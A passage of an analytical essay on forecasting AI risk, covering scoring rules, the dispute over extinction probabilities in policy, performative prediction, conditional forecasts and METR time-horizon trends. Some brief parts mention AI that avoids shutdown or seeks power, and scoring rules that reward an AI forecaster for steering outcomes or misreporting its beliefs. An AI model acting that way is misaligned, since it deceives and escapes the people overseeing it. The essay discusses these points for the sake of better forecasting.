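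Reference classes do not settle the dispute, because each side can choose its own. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, mentions three candidates: search engines, nuclear weapons and the extinction of less intelligent species. The choice largely determines the answer, even if everyone counts correctly. Humans have existed for about 3,000 centuries without dying out, so Laplace's rule gives 1/3,002, or 0.03%, for the next century. Someone who counts fifty major technologies, none of which caused extinction, gets 1/52, or 1.9%, for the next one. Someone who looks at species that had to compete with a more intelligent one may get a figure far above 10%.

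### Why scores cannot settle the disagreement

Suppose the true chance of extinction is 1% and someone forecasts 0.1%. The expected Brier score penalty for this error is the square of the gap, 0.009², or about 0.00008. The penalty for forecasting 80% when the true chance is 70% is 0.01, over 120 times as large, although a government would probably care far more about the tenfold error in the risk of extinction.

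A difference this small takes many results to detect. To be 95% sure that a forecaster who correctly says 1% will outscore one who says 0.1%, we would need about 1,300 independent questions about events with a 1% chance. The logarithmic score penalizes the error more heavily, but we would still need about 700 questions. Human extinction can provide only one result, and no one would be alive to score it.

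Narayanan and Kapoor give much larger numbers. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, they calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to identify the better forecaster with the logarithmic score, and a trillion with the Brier score. They conclude that a habit of overestimating rare risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

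That conclusion is too strong. Their numbers are so high because the two forecasters answer different questions, so differences in luck outweigh differences in skill. If both answer the same questions, about 100,000 questions are enough under either score. Only the 1% of questions with a true chance below 1% help to tell the forecasters apart, so about 1,000 well-chosen questions could be enough. Researchers could collect that many about rare events that recur, such as bank failures. But a good record on bank failures would be weak evidence of anyone's ability to judge the risk of extinction from AI.

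### The case against using these probabilities in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor argue as follows:

1. A government that restricts people's freedom has to justify it, and a probability justifies nothing unless someone can explain where it came from.
2. A probability can come from past cases, from a reliable theory or from a forecaster's judgement.
3. AI extinction has no suitable past cases.
4. There is no suitable theory of it either.
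5. People's judgements differ by orders of magnitude, and nobody can check whose are best.
6. The estimates are probably too high.
7. Governments should therefore not base policy on them, especially costly policy such as restricting AI development.

They compare AI with asteroids. No large asteroid has struck in recorded history, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to larger ones. Data from nuclear tests help show how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. No comparable theory exists for AI.

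The researcher Joseph Carlsmith estimated the chance that AI will seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion in damage by 2070. He split the risk into four steps, gave them probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40% and 65%, and multiplied these to get about 14%. His reasoning is easy to inspect, but each of the four numbers is still a judgement rather than a count of past cases. Reducing each by a fifth would lower the result to 5.5%.

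Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can give probabilities for unique events. They object to governments imposing burdens on people because of beliefs that those people have no reason to share. The Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) misses this main point when it accuses them of misunderstanding Bayesian probability, in which a probability expresses how strongly someone believes something and needs no reference class.

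Hickman makes the stronger reply that governments cannot avoid estimating the risk, because calling it negligible is also an estimate, and a vaguer one. She adds that changes in a forecast can be informative. The Metaculus forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, while commentators contradicted one another. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is good evidence for the value of forecasting wars a few months ahead. It is much weaker evidence for the value of extinction estimates, because Metaculus could score the Ukraine forecast, and forecasters could watch troops gather at the border.

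The claim that the estimates are too high is the weakest part of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people who think AI is extremely powerful are more likely to work on it, and that many forecasters belong to communities that worry about extinction. Both effects are plausible, but they do not show how large the error is. Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest that the harsh penalty for calling an event impossible pushes forecasters towards the top of their range. But someone torn equally between 0.01% and 2% should say about 1%, the average, which is also the right number for weighing costs against benefits.

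Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside reasons why the estimates might be too low, because they think anyone who wants to restrict freedom has to prove the case. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. On AI Snake Oil, the blog where the essay first appeared, a reader named Aryeh Englander objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it. Englander agreed that policies should help even if the risk is negligible, but wanted them to help if it is high as well, which seems right.

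Karger, who helps run the tournaments, concedes in the interview that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains", though he thinks published numbers are useful because people can say how their own views differ from them. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes forecasting tournaments as poorly suited to producing extinction forecasts that policymakers can act on.

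How much this matters depends on the cost of the policy. If a precaution costs one ten-thousandth as much as the loss it would prevent, the C/L threshold is 0.01%. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% and the experts' median of 3% are both well above that, so both groups should support the precaution. Both groups also gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among several threats to humanity, which is consistent with this. If the precaution costs 1% as much as the loss, the threshold lies between the two medians, so the groups should disagree about it, and there is no good way to decide which to believe.

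Some people count the loss of all future generations as part of the harm of extinction. The threshold then falls almost to zero, so even a very small probability of extinction justifies nearly any precaution. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward is reason enough to believe in God.

Narayanan and Kapoor do support forecasts of AI milestones, such as benchmark results and economic effects, where forecasters can build up a record.

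### How far the value of precision carries over

Rounding makes geopolitical forecasts less accurate, which looks like evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view. The table shows how much the average Brier score worsened when Friedman and colleagues replaced each probability with the midpoint of a wider category. Their data cover 1,832 people and 380 questions.

| Rounded to | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
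|---|---|---|
| 2 categories | 31% | 562% |
| 3 categories | 12% | 236% |
| 7 equal categories | 1.9% | 40% |

World politics has no agreed theory and few clear reference classes, yet precise probabilities helped in forecasting it. Complexity alone is therefore no reason to refuse to give a probability for an AI question.

But the results do not show that people can tell a 0.4% risk from a 3% risk. The average forecast came 76 days before the question closed, and Friedman and colleagues say their data cannot describe forecasts several years ahead. The lowest of the seven categories covers 0% to 14%, so it contains both medians for extinction by 2100. Rounding forecasts in that category to its midpoint slightly improved a typical forecaster's Brier score and improved the logarithmic score by 7.5% at the median. So ordinary forecasters' smallest probabilities were often less accurate than a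 flat 7%.

Superforecasters did much better. Rounding their forecasts at these low probabilities made their scores 86% worse on average. Even so, the average superforecaster could reliably distinguish only about eleven levels of probability across the whole scale.

### Countable classes, defensible analogies and neither

To apply the test, a planner can ask people who disagree about the answer to list the past cases they would count.

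| Response | Kind of question | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| They accept the same list, with about ten cases or more, or the same long trend | Countable class | Whether a new benchmark score will pass 80% within 18 months | Start from the base rate or trend, adjust it and score the result |
| They accept several lists but weight them differently | Defensible analogy | Whether AGI will exist by 2036 | Give the lowest and highest answers, and compare both with C/L |
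| They reject each other's lists, or the answers differ a hundredfold or more | Neither | Whether AI will cause extinction by 2100 | Plan with scenarios and report any probability as an opinion |

The limits of ten cases and a hundredfold difference are rough. With fewer than ten cases, one more success or failure can move the estimate by about ten percentage points. A hundredfold range is wide enough to contain the threshold for most hard decisions.

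With a defensible analogy, the planner can rely on the probability if the lowest and highest estimates are on the same side of the threshold for changing plans. If the threshold lies between them, the plan should also work in scenarios where the event happens and where it does not. For example, a business that accepts Davidson's range of 1% to 18% for AGI by 2036 can rely on the probability if it would change its plans only at 30%, but it also needs scenarios if it would change them at 5%.

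Parts of a question in the last group may still have past cases to count. Nobody can estimate the chance of extinction from AI by counting cases, but forecasters can estimate how likely evaluators are to report within two years that an AI system can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. In the study of 22 people, the sceptics gave this a 1% chance by 2030 and said that, if it happened, they would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%.

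## Third test: whether the forecast changes the outcome

Counting past cases assumes that publishing a forecast leaves the next case unchanged. Announcing when Halley's comet will return doesn't alter its orbit. But a newspaper that predicts a bank's collapse can cause it, because depositors read the news and withdraw their money, an effect called reflexivity.

### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

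The comet comes from the sociologist Robert Merton's essay *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), which also describes a sound bank in 1932 that is rumoured to be insolvent. So many depositors believe the rumour and queue for their money that the bank fails, and whoever spread the rumour can point to the failure as proof. For Merton, a self-fulfilling prophecy is a false belief that becomes true because people act on it.

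A self-defeating forecast has the opposite effect, because people who believe it prevent what it predicts. Merton mentioned it only in a footnote, as the "suicidal prophecy". Self-defeating forecasts matter a great deal for AI, because people often publish warnings about AI hoping to prevent what they describe.

### Forecasts that allow for the reaction

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible, because publishing them could make them false. Two papers published in 1954, Herbert Simon's on election polls and Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events*, answered him by showing that a public forecast can be correct if the forecaster allows for people's reaction in advance.

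Suppose there is a 30% chance that an AI system will cause a serious incident this year if nobody publishes a warning. Companies take more care as the published probability rises, and every 10 points of published probability lower the risk by 2 points. If the forecaster publishes P, the risk becomes

R(P) = 30% − 0.2P.

Publishing a forecast of 30% lowers the risk to 24%, so the forecast is 6 percentage points too high. Publishing 24% instead makes the forecast slightly too low, because the risk is then 25.2%. The forecast is correct when P = 30% − 0.2P, which gives P = 30% / 1.2 = 25%. This value is a fixed point of the function R, meaning that R leaves it unchanged.

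A fixed point always exists if the risk responds to the published forecast without sudden jumps. The risk cannot be below a forecast of 0% or above a forecast of 100%, so as the forecast rises from 0% to 100%, the risk must equal it at some point.

Finding a forecast that stays correct once published is harder than proving that one exists. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster must know the whole response, including how much people will believe the forecast. If companies reacted half as strongly in the example, the correct forecast would be 27.3% instead of 25%. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist even in well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

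If a forecast triggers a sudden response at some threshold, there can be no correct number to publish. Suppose a regulator halts the use of an AI system whenever the published risk is above 20%, and a halt cuts the risk from 30% to 5%. Every forecast above 20% is then too high, and every forecast of 20% or less is too low.

Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster with many such cases can still be well calibrated by choosing between forecasts at random. The forecaster could publish 20% in 60% of cases and very slightly more than 20% in the rest. The regulator would halt the system only in the second group, where the risk would be 5% instead of 30%, so incidents would happen in 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 5% = 20% of cases. The forecasts would look almost perfectly calibrated, although the risk in each case was either 30% or 5%.

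### When a forecast selects the outcome

Sometimes more than one forecast would be correct once people have responded to it. Suppose governments are negotiating a treaty on testing AI systems, and each will sign only if it expects most of the others to sign. If the published probability that the treaty takes effect is above 50%, enough governments sign to make the real chance 80%. Otherwise the real chance is 10%. A published forecast of either 80% or 10% would therefore be correct. Even a forecaster who understands the governments perfectly has to choose which of the two to publish, and that choice largely determines whether the treaty takes effect.

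The Brier score, on which lower is better, favours the pessimistic forecast. A correct forecast of 10% has an expected score of 0.09, while a correct forecast of 80% has an expected score of 0.16. A forecaster who is paid for accuracy therefore has a reason to give the treaty the lower probability.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example in which a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers react to the forecast, and the resulting probability of a run equals the forecast at 10%, 60% and 90%. The expected Brier score is 0.09 at both 10% and 90%, so it gives the AI no reason to choose the forecast that makes a run unlikely over the one that makes it likely.

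Whether a forecast tends to fulfil or defeat itself depends on how people respond to each other. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, and drivers who avoid roads where they expect a traffic jam are hermits. AI companies that hurry because they expect their rivals to hurry are trackers, so a forecast of a race could help to start one. Similarly, Merton argued that two countries that believe war between them is inevitable build up their armies against each other, which makes war more likely.

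### Performative prediction in machine learning

Machine-learning models can also change the data they predict. If a traffic app sends drivers away from a road where it predicts a jam, the road may stay clear, and the app's next training data will include the effect of its own advice. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues named this problem and gave it a mathematical framework in *Performative Prediction* (2020).

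Companies usually deal with changing data by retraining the model. In the incident example, the equivalent is to publish 30%, observe a risk of 24%, publish 24%, observe 25.2%, and so on. Each error is a fifth of the previous one, so the forecasts soon settle at 25%. Perdomo and colleagues call such a result performatively stable, meaning the model fits the data its own use produces. Retraining can fail if people overreact. If every 10 points of published probability lowered the risk by 15 points, each new forecast would miss by more than the last until it hit 0% or 100%.

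Later work has made stable models easier to find. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that online algorithms, which update after each new case, reach stability if their average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight.

But stable forecasts can be poor ones. In an example from Perdomo's 2025 paper, an event's probability is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it if the forecast is higher. Always forecasting about 50% is stable and well calibrated but gives a Brier score of 0.25. Always forecasting 0% would make the event happen only 1% of the time, for a better score of 0.01. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes learning, which means finding patterns in people's behaviour, from steering, which means changing it.

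The methods for reaching stability need many predictions, and they need people to keep responding in the same way. They can work for a traffic app, which has both conditions every day, but not for a forecast of the first treaty on AI testing, because the forecaster gets only one attempt.

### Forecasts that may have changed AI

The best-documented example in computing is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. According to Sarma and colleagues, the Semiconductor Industry Association used it in 1994 as the baseline for a technology roadmap, which helped companies, investors and governments coordinate their research. In 1996 Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep pace. This is good evidence that the forecast influenced the industry, but it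 does not show how much more slowly chips would have improved without it. The long fall in computing prices therefore partly reflects a shared target, and it could slow if companies stopped aiming for that target.

The effect of AGI forecasts on investment is more speculative. Sarma and colleagues write that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent and so may speed up development, while pessimistic ones may slow it, but they do not estimate the size of either effect. A CNBC report that they cite put the largest technology companies' planned spending for 2025 at more than $300 billion. Forecast dates for AGI had moved earlier over the preceding years, but new AI models could have caused both the earlier dates and the spending. Spending also affects forecasts, since Davidson's estimated probability of AGI by 2036 was higher if companies spent more on training.

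There is some evidence that forecasts influence policy advice. Some leaders of AI companies predict AGI within one to four years. Writing for US policymakers in 2026, Sarma and colleagues treat this possibility as a reason to prepare urgently. That doesn't show that any government changed its laws or budget because of a forecast.

Researchers have measured such effects more directly for elections. *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls?* reports a survey experiment in which people who learned that a party was gaining in the polls became more likely to vote for it. The experiment found no sympathy vote for losing parties. Researchers could similarly show AGI forecasts to randomly chosen investors or officials and compare their decisions with those of a group that had not seen the forecasts.

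Benchmarks also become targets, but this is a slightly different problem from a forecast changing the outcome. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. According to Sarma and colleagues, the mathematicians who contributed to it learned this only on the day OpenAI announced o3's score. Such access can make a score less informative, but a forecast of the score may still be accurate. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) warns against treating performative prediction as Goodhart's law under another name. AI companies want high scores whether or not anyone forecasts them, so publishing a forecast probably changes the result very little.

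Warnings about incidents or job losses are different, because their readers can often prevent the harm. A doctor who predicts that a patient will develop a disease hopes that treatment will prove the prediction wrong. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) uses medical prediction to illustrate how the wish to change an outcome can conflict with the wish to be accurate.

### Why self-defeating forecasts get unfair scores

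The regulator in the earlier example halts an AI system when the published risk is above 20%. Forecaster A says 30%, which is the risk without a halt, and Forecaster B says 5%. The regulator follows A's forecast and halts the system, so the risk falls to 5%. If no incident happens, A's Brier score is 0.09 and B's is 0.0025, so B looks better. But if the regulator had followed B's forecast, it would not have halted the system, and the risk would have been 30%.

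Scoring more cases would not help. If the regulator always listened to A, then over many years A's score would average 0.11 and B's about 0.05. When nothing happens after a warning, the forecaster gets the same score whether the danger never existed, the warning worked, or people were lucky. Self-fulfilling forecasts are unfairly rewarded instead. Someone who said there was a 100% chance that Merton's sound bank would fail gets a perfect Brier score of 0.

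The Brier score can also reward exaggeration. In the example where the correct forecast is 25%, the expected score for publishing 25% is 0.1875. Publishing 28.6% gives a slightly better score, 0.1857, because the stronger warning makes the incident rarer and therefore easier to predict. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that forecasts with the best expected score generally differ from what the forecaster believes. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common. Chan (2022) reaches a similar conclusion in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* and proposes a simple class of scoring rules that removes the incentive to manipulate events.

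A forecaster can keep a forecast from changing the outcome by sealing it until the date has passed. The forecast can then be scored fairly, but nobody can act on its warning.

### One probability for each response

Conditional forecasts are usually a better solution. The forecaster can publish two numbers instead of one, such as a 30% risk if the regulator does nothing and a 5% risk if it halts the system. Publishing them may change what the regulator does, but it need not change the risk under each choice. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses this method when it forecasts global temperatures for several possible levels of greenhouse gas emissions.

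Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) show in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that this works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the response named in it. If the warning also makes companies more careful, the risk without a halt will be lower than 30%, and the forecaster must include the companies' response in the condition too.

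Scoring is still a problem, because we only see the result of the choice someone made. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example in which a ministry chooses between two retraining plans by picking the one with the higher forecast of success. Plan X has a 50% chance of success and plan Y has a 25% chance. An honest forecaster leads the ministry to choose X and has an expected Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster who falsely gives X only a 20% chance leads the ministry to choose Y and gets a better expected score, about 0.19. The ministry gets the worse plan, and nobody finds out that the forecast for X was false, because the ministry never tries X.

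Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot solve this in general. One of their remedies is to pay the forecaster according to how well the chosen plan works, which gives the forecaster and the ministry the same goal.

### The probability given a policy is not the policy's effect

An accurate conditional forecast can still mislead the person who has to decide. Suppose a government is considering a licensing system for AI, and licensing would halve the risk of a serious incident whatever happens. The government is much more likely to introduce it if AI systems turn out to be dangerous. Imagine 2,000 equally likely futures, half with dangerous systems and half with safer ones:

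| | Futures with licensing | Incidents | Futures without licensing | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous systems | 800 | 160 (20%) | 200 | 80 (40%) |
| Safer systems | 100 | 5 (5%) | 900 | 90 (10%) |
| All | 900 | 165 (18%) | 1,100 | 170 (15%) |

In this example, licensing halves the risk of an incident whether the AI systems are dangerous or relatively safe. The risk would be 12.5% if the government always introduced licensing and 25% if it never did. Yet a perfect forecaster would say that the chance of an incident is 18% if the government introduces licensing and 15% if it doesn't. Licensing looks harmful in these forecasts because the government is more likely to introduce it when the systems are dangerous, which is also when incidents are more likely. Statisticians call this confounding.

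This problem is central to a debate about futarchy, the idea of making decisions with conditional prediction markets. Such a market cancels all bets and refunds the money unless a certain event happens, so its price is an estimate of the probability given that event. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, argues that these prices do not show the effects of decisions. If an American president declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine, traders would also learn something about the president's mood, so they might raise the probability of nuclear war by more than the zone itself would. Dynomight had already compared conditional markets to observational studies in *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022).

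Letting the market make the decision does not obviously help. Dynomight imagines two coins. Coin A has a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B always lands the same way, with a 59% chance that it is heads and a 41% chance that it is tails. The market will toss whichever coin has the higher price, pay $1 for heads, and refund bets on the other. A trader may pay more for B, because if others discover that it always lands tails, its price will fall and the trader will get a refund. B's price can therefore be higher even though A is more likely to land heads.

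In the comments, a critic who linked to a reply on Overcoming Bias, economist Robin Hanson's blog, wrote that prices settle on the most profitable conditional estimate, which is also the one to use for decisions. Dynomight asked whether this meant that prices show the effect of a decision, and the critic declined to take a position. Another commenter objected that traders have no reason to overpay once their own bids could trigger the toss. The prices of unlikely options would then be unreliable, but the highest-priced option might still be the best.

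The second objection is partly valid when a market makes the decision. It does not apply to the licensing example, where the government decides for its own reasons. Hanson acknowledged in 2013 that prices can be seriously distorted when decision makers know things that traders do not.

Forecasters can reduce the problem by including the danger in the condition. If evaluators find the systems dangerous, the forecasts would then be 20% with licensing and 40% without it. Governments can also make some decisions at random. If the labour ministry chose by lottery which regions received retraining subsidies, the difference between the forecasts for the two groups would show the effect of the subsidies. Nobody can do this for a single national law, so a planner has to ask what else would probably be true if the law passed.

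### Who reads the forecast, can they act, and would they?

To apply the test, a planner can ask who will read the forecast, whether those readers can affect the outcome before the deadline, and whether the forecast would change what they do. If any answer rules out a reaction, an ordinary probability forecast is enough. Short deadlines make a reaction less likely because readers have less time to respond. Some Covid-19 forecasters covered only the next few weeks for this reason.

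| Question | Readers | Can they act in time? | Would the forecast change what they do? | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the top score on a new benchmark pass 80% within six months? | AI companies | Yes | Hardly, since they already want a high score | One probability |
| Will an AI system cause a serious incident this year? | Regulators and AI companies | Yes | Yes, to prevent it | A probability for each response |
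| Will a treaty on testing AI take effect? | Governments | Yes | Yes, each following the others | Scenarios with and without the treaty |

The size of the reaction matters too. The published warning in the first example lowered the risk from 30% to 25%. A company that takes precautions at any risk above 20% would take them either way, but one with a threshold of 27% would take them at 30% and not at 25%.

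## Fourth test: whether sudden breaks drive the outcome

Even a forecast that nobody reacts to can fail because of a sudden break. What matters is how often breaks happen and whether anyone can estimate that rate. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of past technologies that the organisation extended until 2020, contains examples of three cases:

- On a smooth trend, breaks are rare or small. The energy that particle accelerators reach has never jumped more than ten years ahead of its earlier pace. Here a trend baseline is enough.
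- On a trend with occasional jumps, breaks happen often enough to count. The longest bridge span has jumped more than ten years ahead of its trend eight times. A probability forecast still works if it allows for the chance of a jump.
- Sometimes one event of unknown frequency decides the outcome. Explosives went from about half to twice the power of TNT over roughly a thousand years, and then the nuclear weapons of 1945 were about 4,500 times as powerful. Nothing in that record could have told a forecaster in 1930 how likely such a leap was.

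Only the case of a single decisive event defeats probability forecasting outright, and there planners should rely on scenarios.

### How long a trend forecast lasts

The yearly chance of a break compounds like the yearly risk of nuclear war in the first test. If that chance is h, the probability that a trend lasts T years without a break is (1 − h)^T. If the yearly chance is 10%, a five-year forecast that simply extends the trend applies in only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of futures.

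| Yearly chance of a break | Trend lasts 1 year | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 96% | 90% | 82% |
| 10% | 90% | 81% | 59% | 35% |
| 30% | 70% | 49% | 17% | 3% |

Suppose a company extends the present trend to forecast what it will pay for AI services in five years, and gives an 80% range. If the chance of a break is 10% each year, the chance of five years without one is 59%. If a break always pushes the cost outside the range, the range will contain the result in only 47% of futures (0.8 × 59%). Widening it to cover every future without a break raises this to 59%. To reach 80%, the range must also cover about half of the futures with a break, so the company needs to know roughly how large breaks are.

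If the company doesn't know that, it can instead make a conditional forecast, giving an 80% range for the cost if no break occurs and a 41% chance that one does. Anyone can score both parts later if the company has written down beforehand what counts as a break.

This arithmetic requires a value for h. If h could be anywhere from 2% to 30%, the trend's chance of lasting five years is between 17% and 90%, a range too wide for most decisions. Its chance of lasting one year is between 70% and 98%, so extending a trend for a few months is often reasonable even when nobody knows how common breaks are.

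### Jumps in past technologies

AI Impacts wanted to know whether AI might reach human-level ability in a sudden leap. Its researchers listed inventions with a reputation for being sudden, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin, and added suggestions from the public. They then looked for historical data on related measures, such as the weight of cotton one person could clean in a day. This gave them 38 trends in about 21 areas.

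The researchers measured each jump by how many years early it came. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new record of 800 is 100 years of progress at the old rate, but it took only five years, so it came 95 years early. The researchers counted jumps of at least 10 years and called those of at least 100 years large. They also judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to stand out.

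| | Jumps of 10 years or more | Jumps of 100 years or more | Large jumps from a clear trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number found | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 of 38 | 15 of 38 | 12 of 38 |

Only ten events caused the 14 large jumps from a clear trend, because some events moved several trends at once. These events include the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and the George Washington Bridge. The researchers chose trends they thought might contain jumps, so they treat the frequency of jumps in these trends as a loose upper limit for technology in general.

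The counts are hard to turn into a yearly chance for AI. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) gives two rates for large jumps from a clear trend, about 0.1% per trend per year and 1.4% of new data points. For a measure with a new data point every month, the yearly rate gives a 0.5% chance of such a jump within five years, while the rate per data point gives 57%. Data points in the historical trends were often years or decades apart, so 57% is probably far too high for AI, but nobody knows by how much.

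The size of a jump also depends on the curve the forecaster fitted. The *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century steamship, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve whose growth rate rises over time.

Two of the trends concerned AI, and neither contained a jump of ten years. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other was the error rate in an image-recognition contest, which had only two years of data before the neural network AlexNet won it in 2012.

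This is weak reassurance, because measuring jumps in years of progress misses large jumps on fast trends. If the task time horizon doubles every seven months, a ten-year jump would multiply it by more than 100,000. A hundredfold increase overnight would put it less than four years ahead of the trend, so it would not count as a break. For AI, it makes more sense to define a break as a change large enough to alter the planner's decision.

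Jumps also tend to come with a lasting change of pace. Grace found a sharp change in the growth rate in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. For example, the highest temperature at which a material superconducts (conducts electricity without resistance) rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a new material caused a jump in 1987, and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who has just seen a jump should not assume the old pace will return.

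### Abrupt abilities in language models

The best-known debate about sudden breaks in AI began in 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They described abilities that larger models had and smaller models lacked. For example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction until they reached 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), when scores rose sharply. If abilities appear this way, nobody can predict them by extending the scores of smaller models.

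In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that the jumps mostly came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has ten independent parts and counts as correct only if every part is right. A model that gets each part right half the time will give a correct answer 0.1% of the time. At 80% per part it will succeed 11% of the time, at 90% it will succeed 35% of the time, and at 99% it will succeed 90% of the time. Steady improvement on the parts then looks like a sudden jump in the share of correct answers. When researchers gave partial credit by scoring the probability that a model assigned to the right answer, many of the jumps became smooth curves.

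Scoring does not seem to explain every apparent leap. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported that on some tasks models do no better than guessing until their training error falls below a threshold, even under smooth scores. Sarma and colleagues say the dispute weakens claims of sudden leaps but fits steady progress driven by larger models.

A planner may see a sudden jump in usefulness whichever side is right. A company that needs all ten steps of a process to work gets almost nothing from an AI that succeeds at each step 50% of the time, and a great deal from one that succeeds 99% of the time. The forecaster should therefore find a measure that improves smoothly, such as accuracy per step, forecast that, and convert it into the chance that the whole process works. The conversion is less reliable if errors tend to occur together.

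### The task time horizon

METR's task time horizon is the most useful AI trend for this test because it covers several years and many models. It has grown roughly exponentially over that period, but the growth rate has changed.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | About 7 months | 3.3 times |
| From 2023, as estimated in January 2026 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
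| As reported in November 2026 | About 3.6 months | 10 times |

The figure for 2023 onwards comes from METR (2026), which had just added longer tasks to its test. On the older set of tasks, the doubling time for the same period was 165 days. The latest figure is from The Information, as reported by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

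The choice between these paces matters more for longer-range forecasts. If the starting point is 40 hours in November 2026, doubling every seven months gives about 12 working weeks by the end of 2028, while doubling every 3.6 months gives about 120 working weeks, or more than two years of work.

A change of pace is hard to recognise while it is happening. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, put the doubling time in 2025 at about 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024. But it noted that the data also fitted a single jump from the release of OpenAI's o3, followed by the older pace. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* later predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies were spending much of their computing power on reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success. The November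 figures show no slowdown yet.

An approaching ceiling would be even harder to see. METR does not fit a logistic curve, which grows exponentially at first and then levels off, because it has seen no sign of slowing and small differences in early data would produce very different ceilings. On such a curve, the shortfall from exponential growth equals the share of the ceiling already reached. At a tenth of the ceiling, the horizon is only 10% below the exponential trend. In March 2026, METR (2026) explained that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered recent estimates by up to 20%, so a 10% shortfall could easily go unnoticed. By the time the shortfall reaches 50%, which would be hard to miss, the horizon can double only once more.

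Measuring tasks by human working time causes another problem, because METR's method assumes that each doubling in that time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They estimated how hard each task was for AI and compared that with how long it took people. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that took people 2 minutes and tasks that took 30, so moving from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their model also predicted results better than METR's approach did on tasks that were not used to fit it.

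GPT-4, at about 4 minutes, was within this easy stretch, so some of the growth after 2023 may have required less progress than it appeared to. That does not explain why growth stayed fast after models passed 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that overall growth has been exponential.

The trend can also break for one kind of work and not for another. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that on software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas, the 50% time horizon in early 2026 was about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks, compared with an expected gap of about 4 times. On such tasks, an AI can write its own tests and keep fixing errors until the program passes, so a mistake rarely ruins the result. Beyond some point, each doubling of the time horizon may be easier than the one before, which would make growth faster than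 exponential.

Progress is slower on work whose quality is hard to check, such as choosing a research direction. According to Newsroom America, reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm. A forecaster who wants to extend the trend should first ask whether the question concerns work that is easy or hard to check.

### When AI does much of the research

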